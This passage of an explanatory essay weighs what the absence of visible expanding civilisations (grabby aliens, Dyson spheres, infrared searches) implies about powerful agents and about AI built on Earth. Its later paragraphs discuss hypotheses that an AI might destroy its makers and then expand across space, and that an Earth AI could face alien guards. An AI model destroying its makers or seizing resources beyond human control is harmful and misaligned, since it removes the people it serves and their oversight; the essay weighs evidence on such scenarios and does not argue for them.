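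There would be even less warning if the first machines took time to alter their surroundings. If they needed 20 million years to make a galaxy look different, probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light would get here before any sign of the project. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* describes how faster expansion and a longer delay before visible changes both reduce the chance of seeing the expansion from outside.

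People might also never have evolved if such a civilisation had already taken over our region. Every species that evolves naturally may therefore find its own neighbourhood untouched, even if expanding civilisations fill much of the universe. Hanson and colleagues use this selection effect in their "grabby aliens" model, which Ivliev discusses, to explain why we don't see an expanding frontier.

The searches are still useful despite the selection effect, because a slow expansion, or a civilisation that uses most of its own galaxy's light and stays there, could be visible for billions of years without reaching us. The infrared results count mainly against agents of these kinds. They provide little evidence about civilisations that expand at 99% of the speed of light, use very little energy, or died out long ago. They are also consistent with nobody else having built such machines.

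### What this says about an AI built on Earth

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that powerful agents usually run visible projects and that they usually don't. If astronomers would have had a 90% chance of seeing a project by now in the first case, seeing none should lower the probability of that case from 50% to 9%. If the chance was only 1%, because such agents are extremely rare or hard to see, the probability falls only to 49.7%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so the lack of sightings is weak evidence about what powerful agents prefer.

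Astronomical observation is even weaker evidence about a particular AI. Training would shape the goals and discount rate of a system built on Earth, and alien agents may not have acquired theirs in a similar way. Even a confirmed Dyson sphere would show only that one agent wanted the energy and was able to collect it.

Ivliev mentions Garrett's proposal that AI may destroy civilisations before they can settle on other planets. This could explain why we see no civilisations, but not why we see no machines, because an AI that outlived its makers could still expand. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* lists an AI accident as one possible cause of rapid expansion. The lack of visible machines is therefore some evidence against AI systems often destroying their makers and then expanding slowly and conspicuously, but it is almost no evidence about AI systems that expand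 at close to the speed of light.

A dormant civilisation nearby could matter much more, because an AI from Earth might not be free to choose between expanding now and waiting. Sandberg and colleagues think such a civilisation would leave machines on guard to stop younger civilisations from wasting its resources, and might forbid them to launch self-copying probes for large-scale settlement. There is no evidence that such guards exist, and humanity has not yet done anything that would provoke them.
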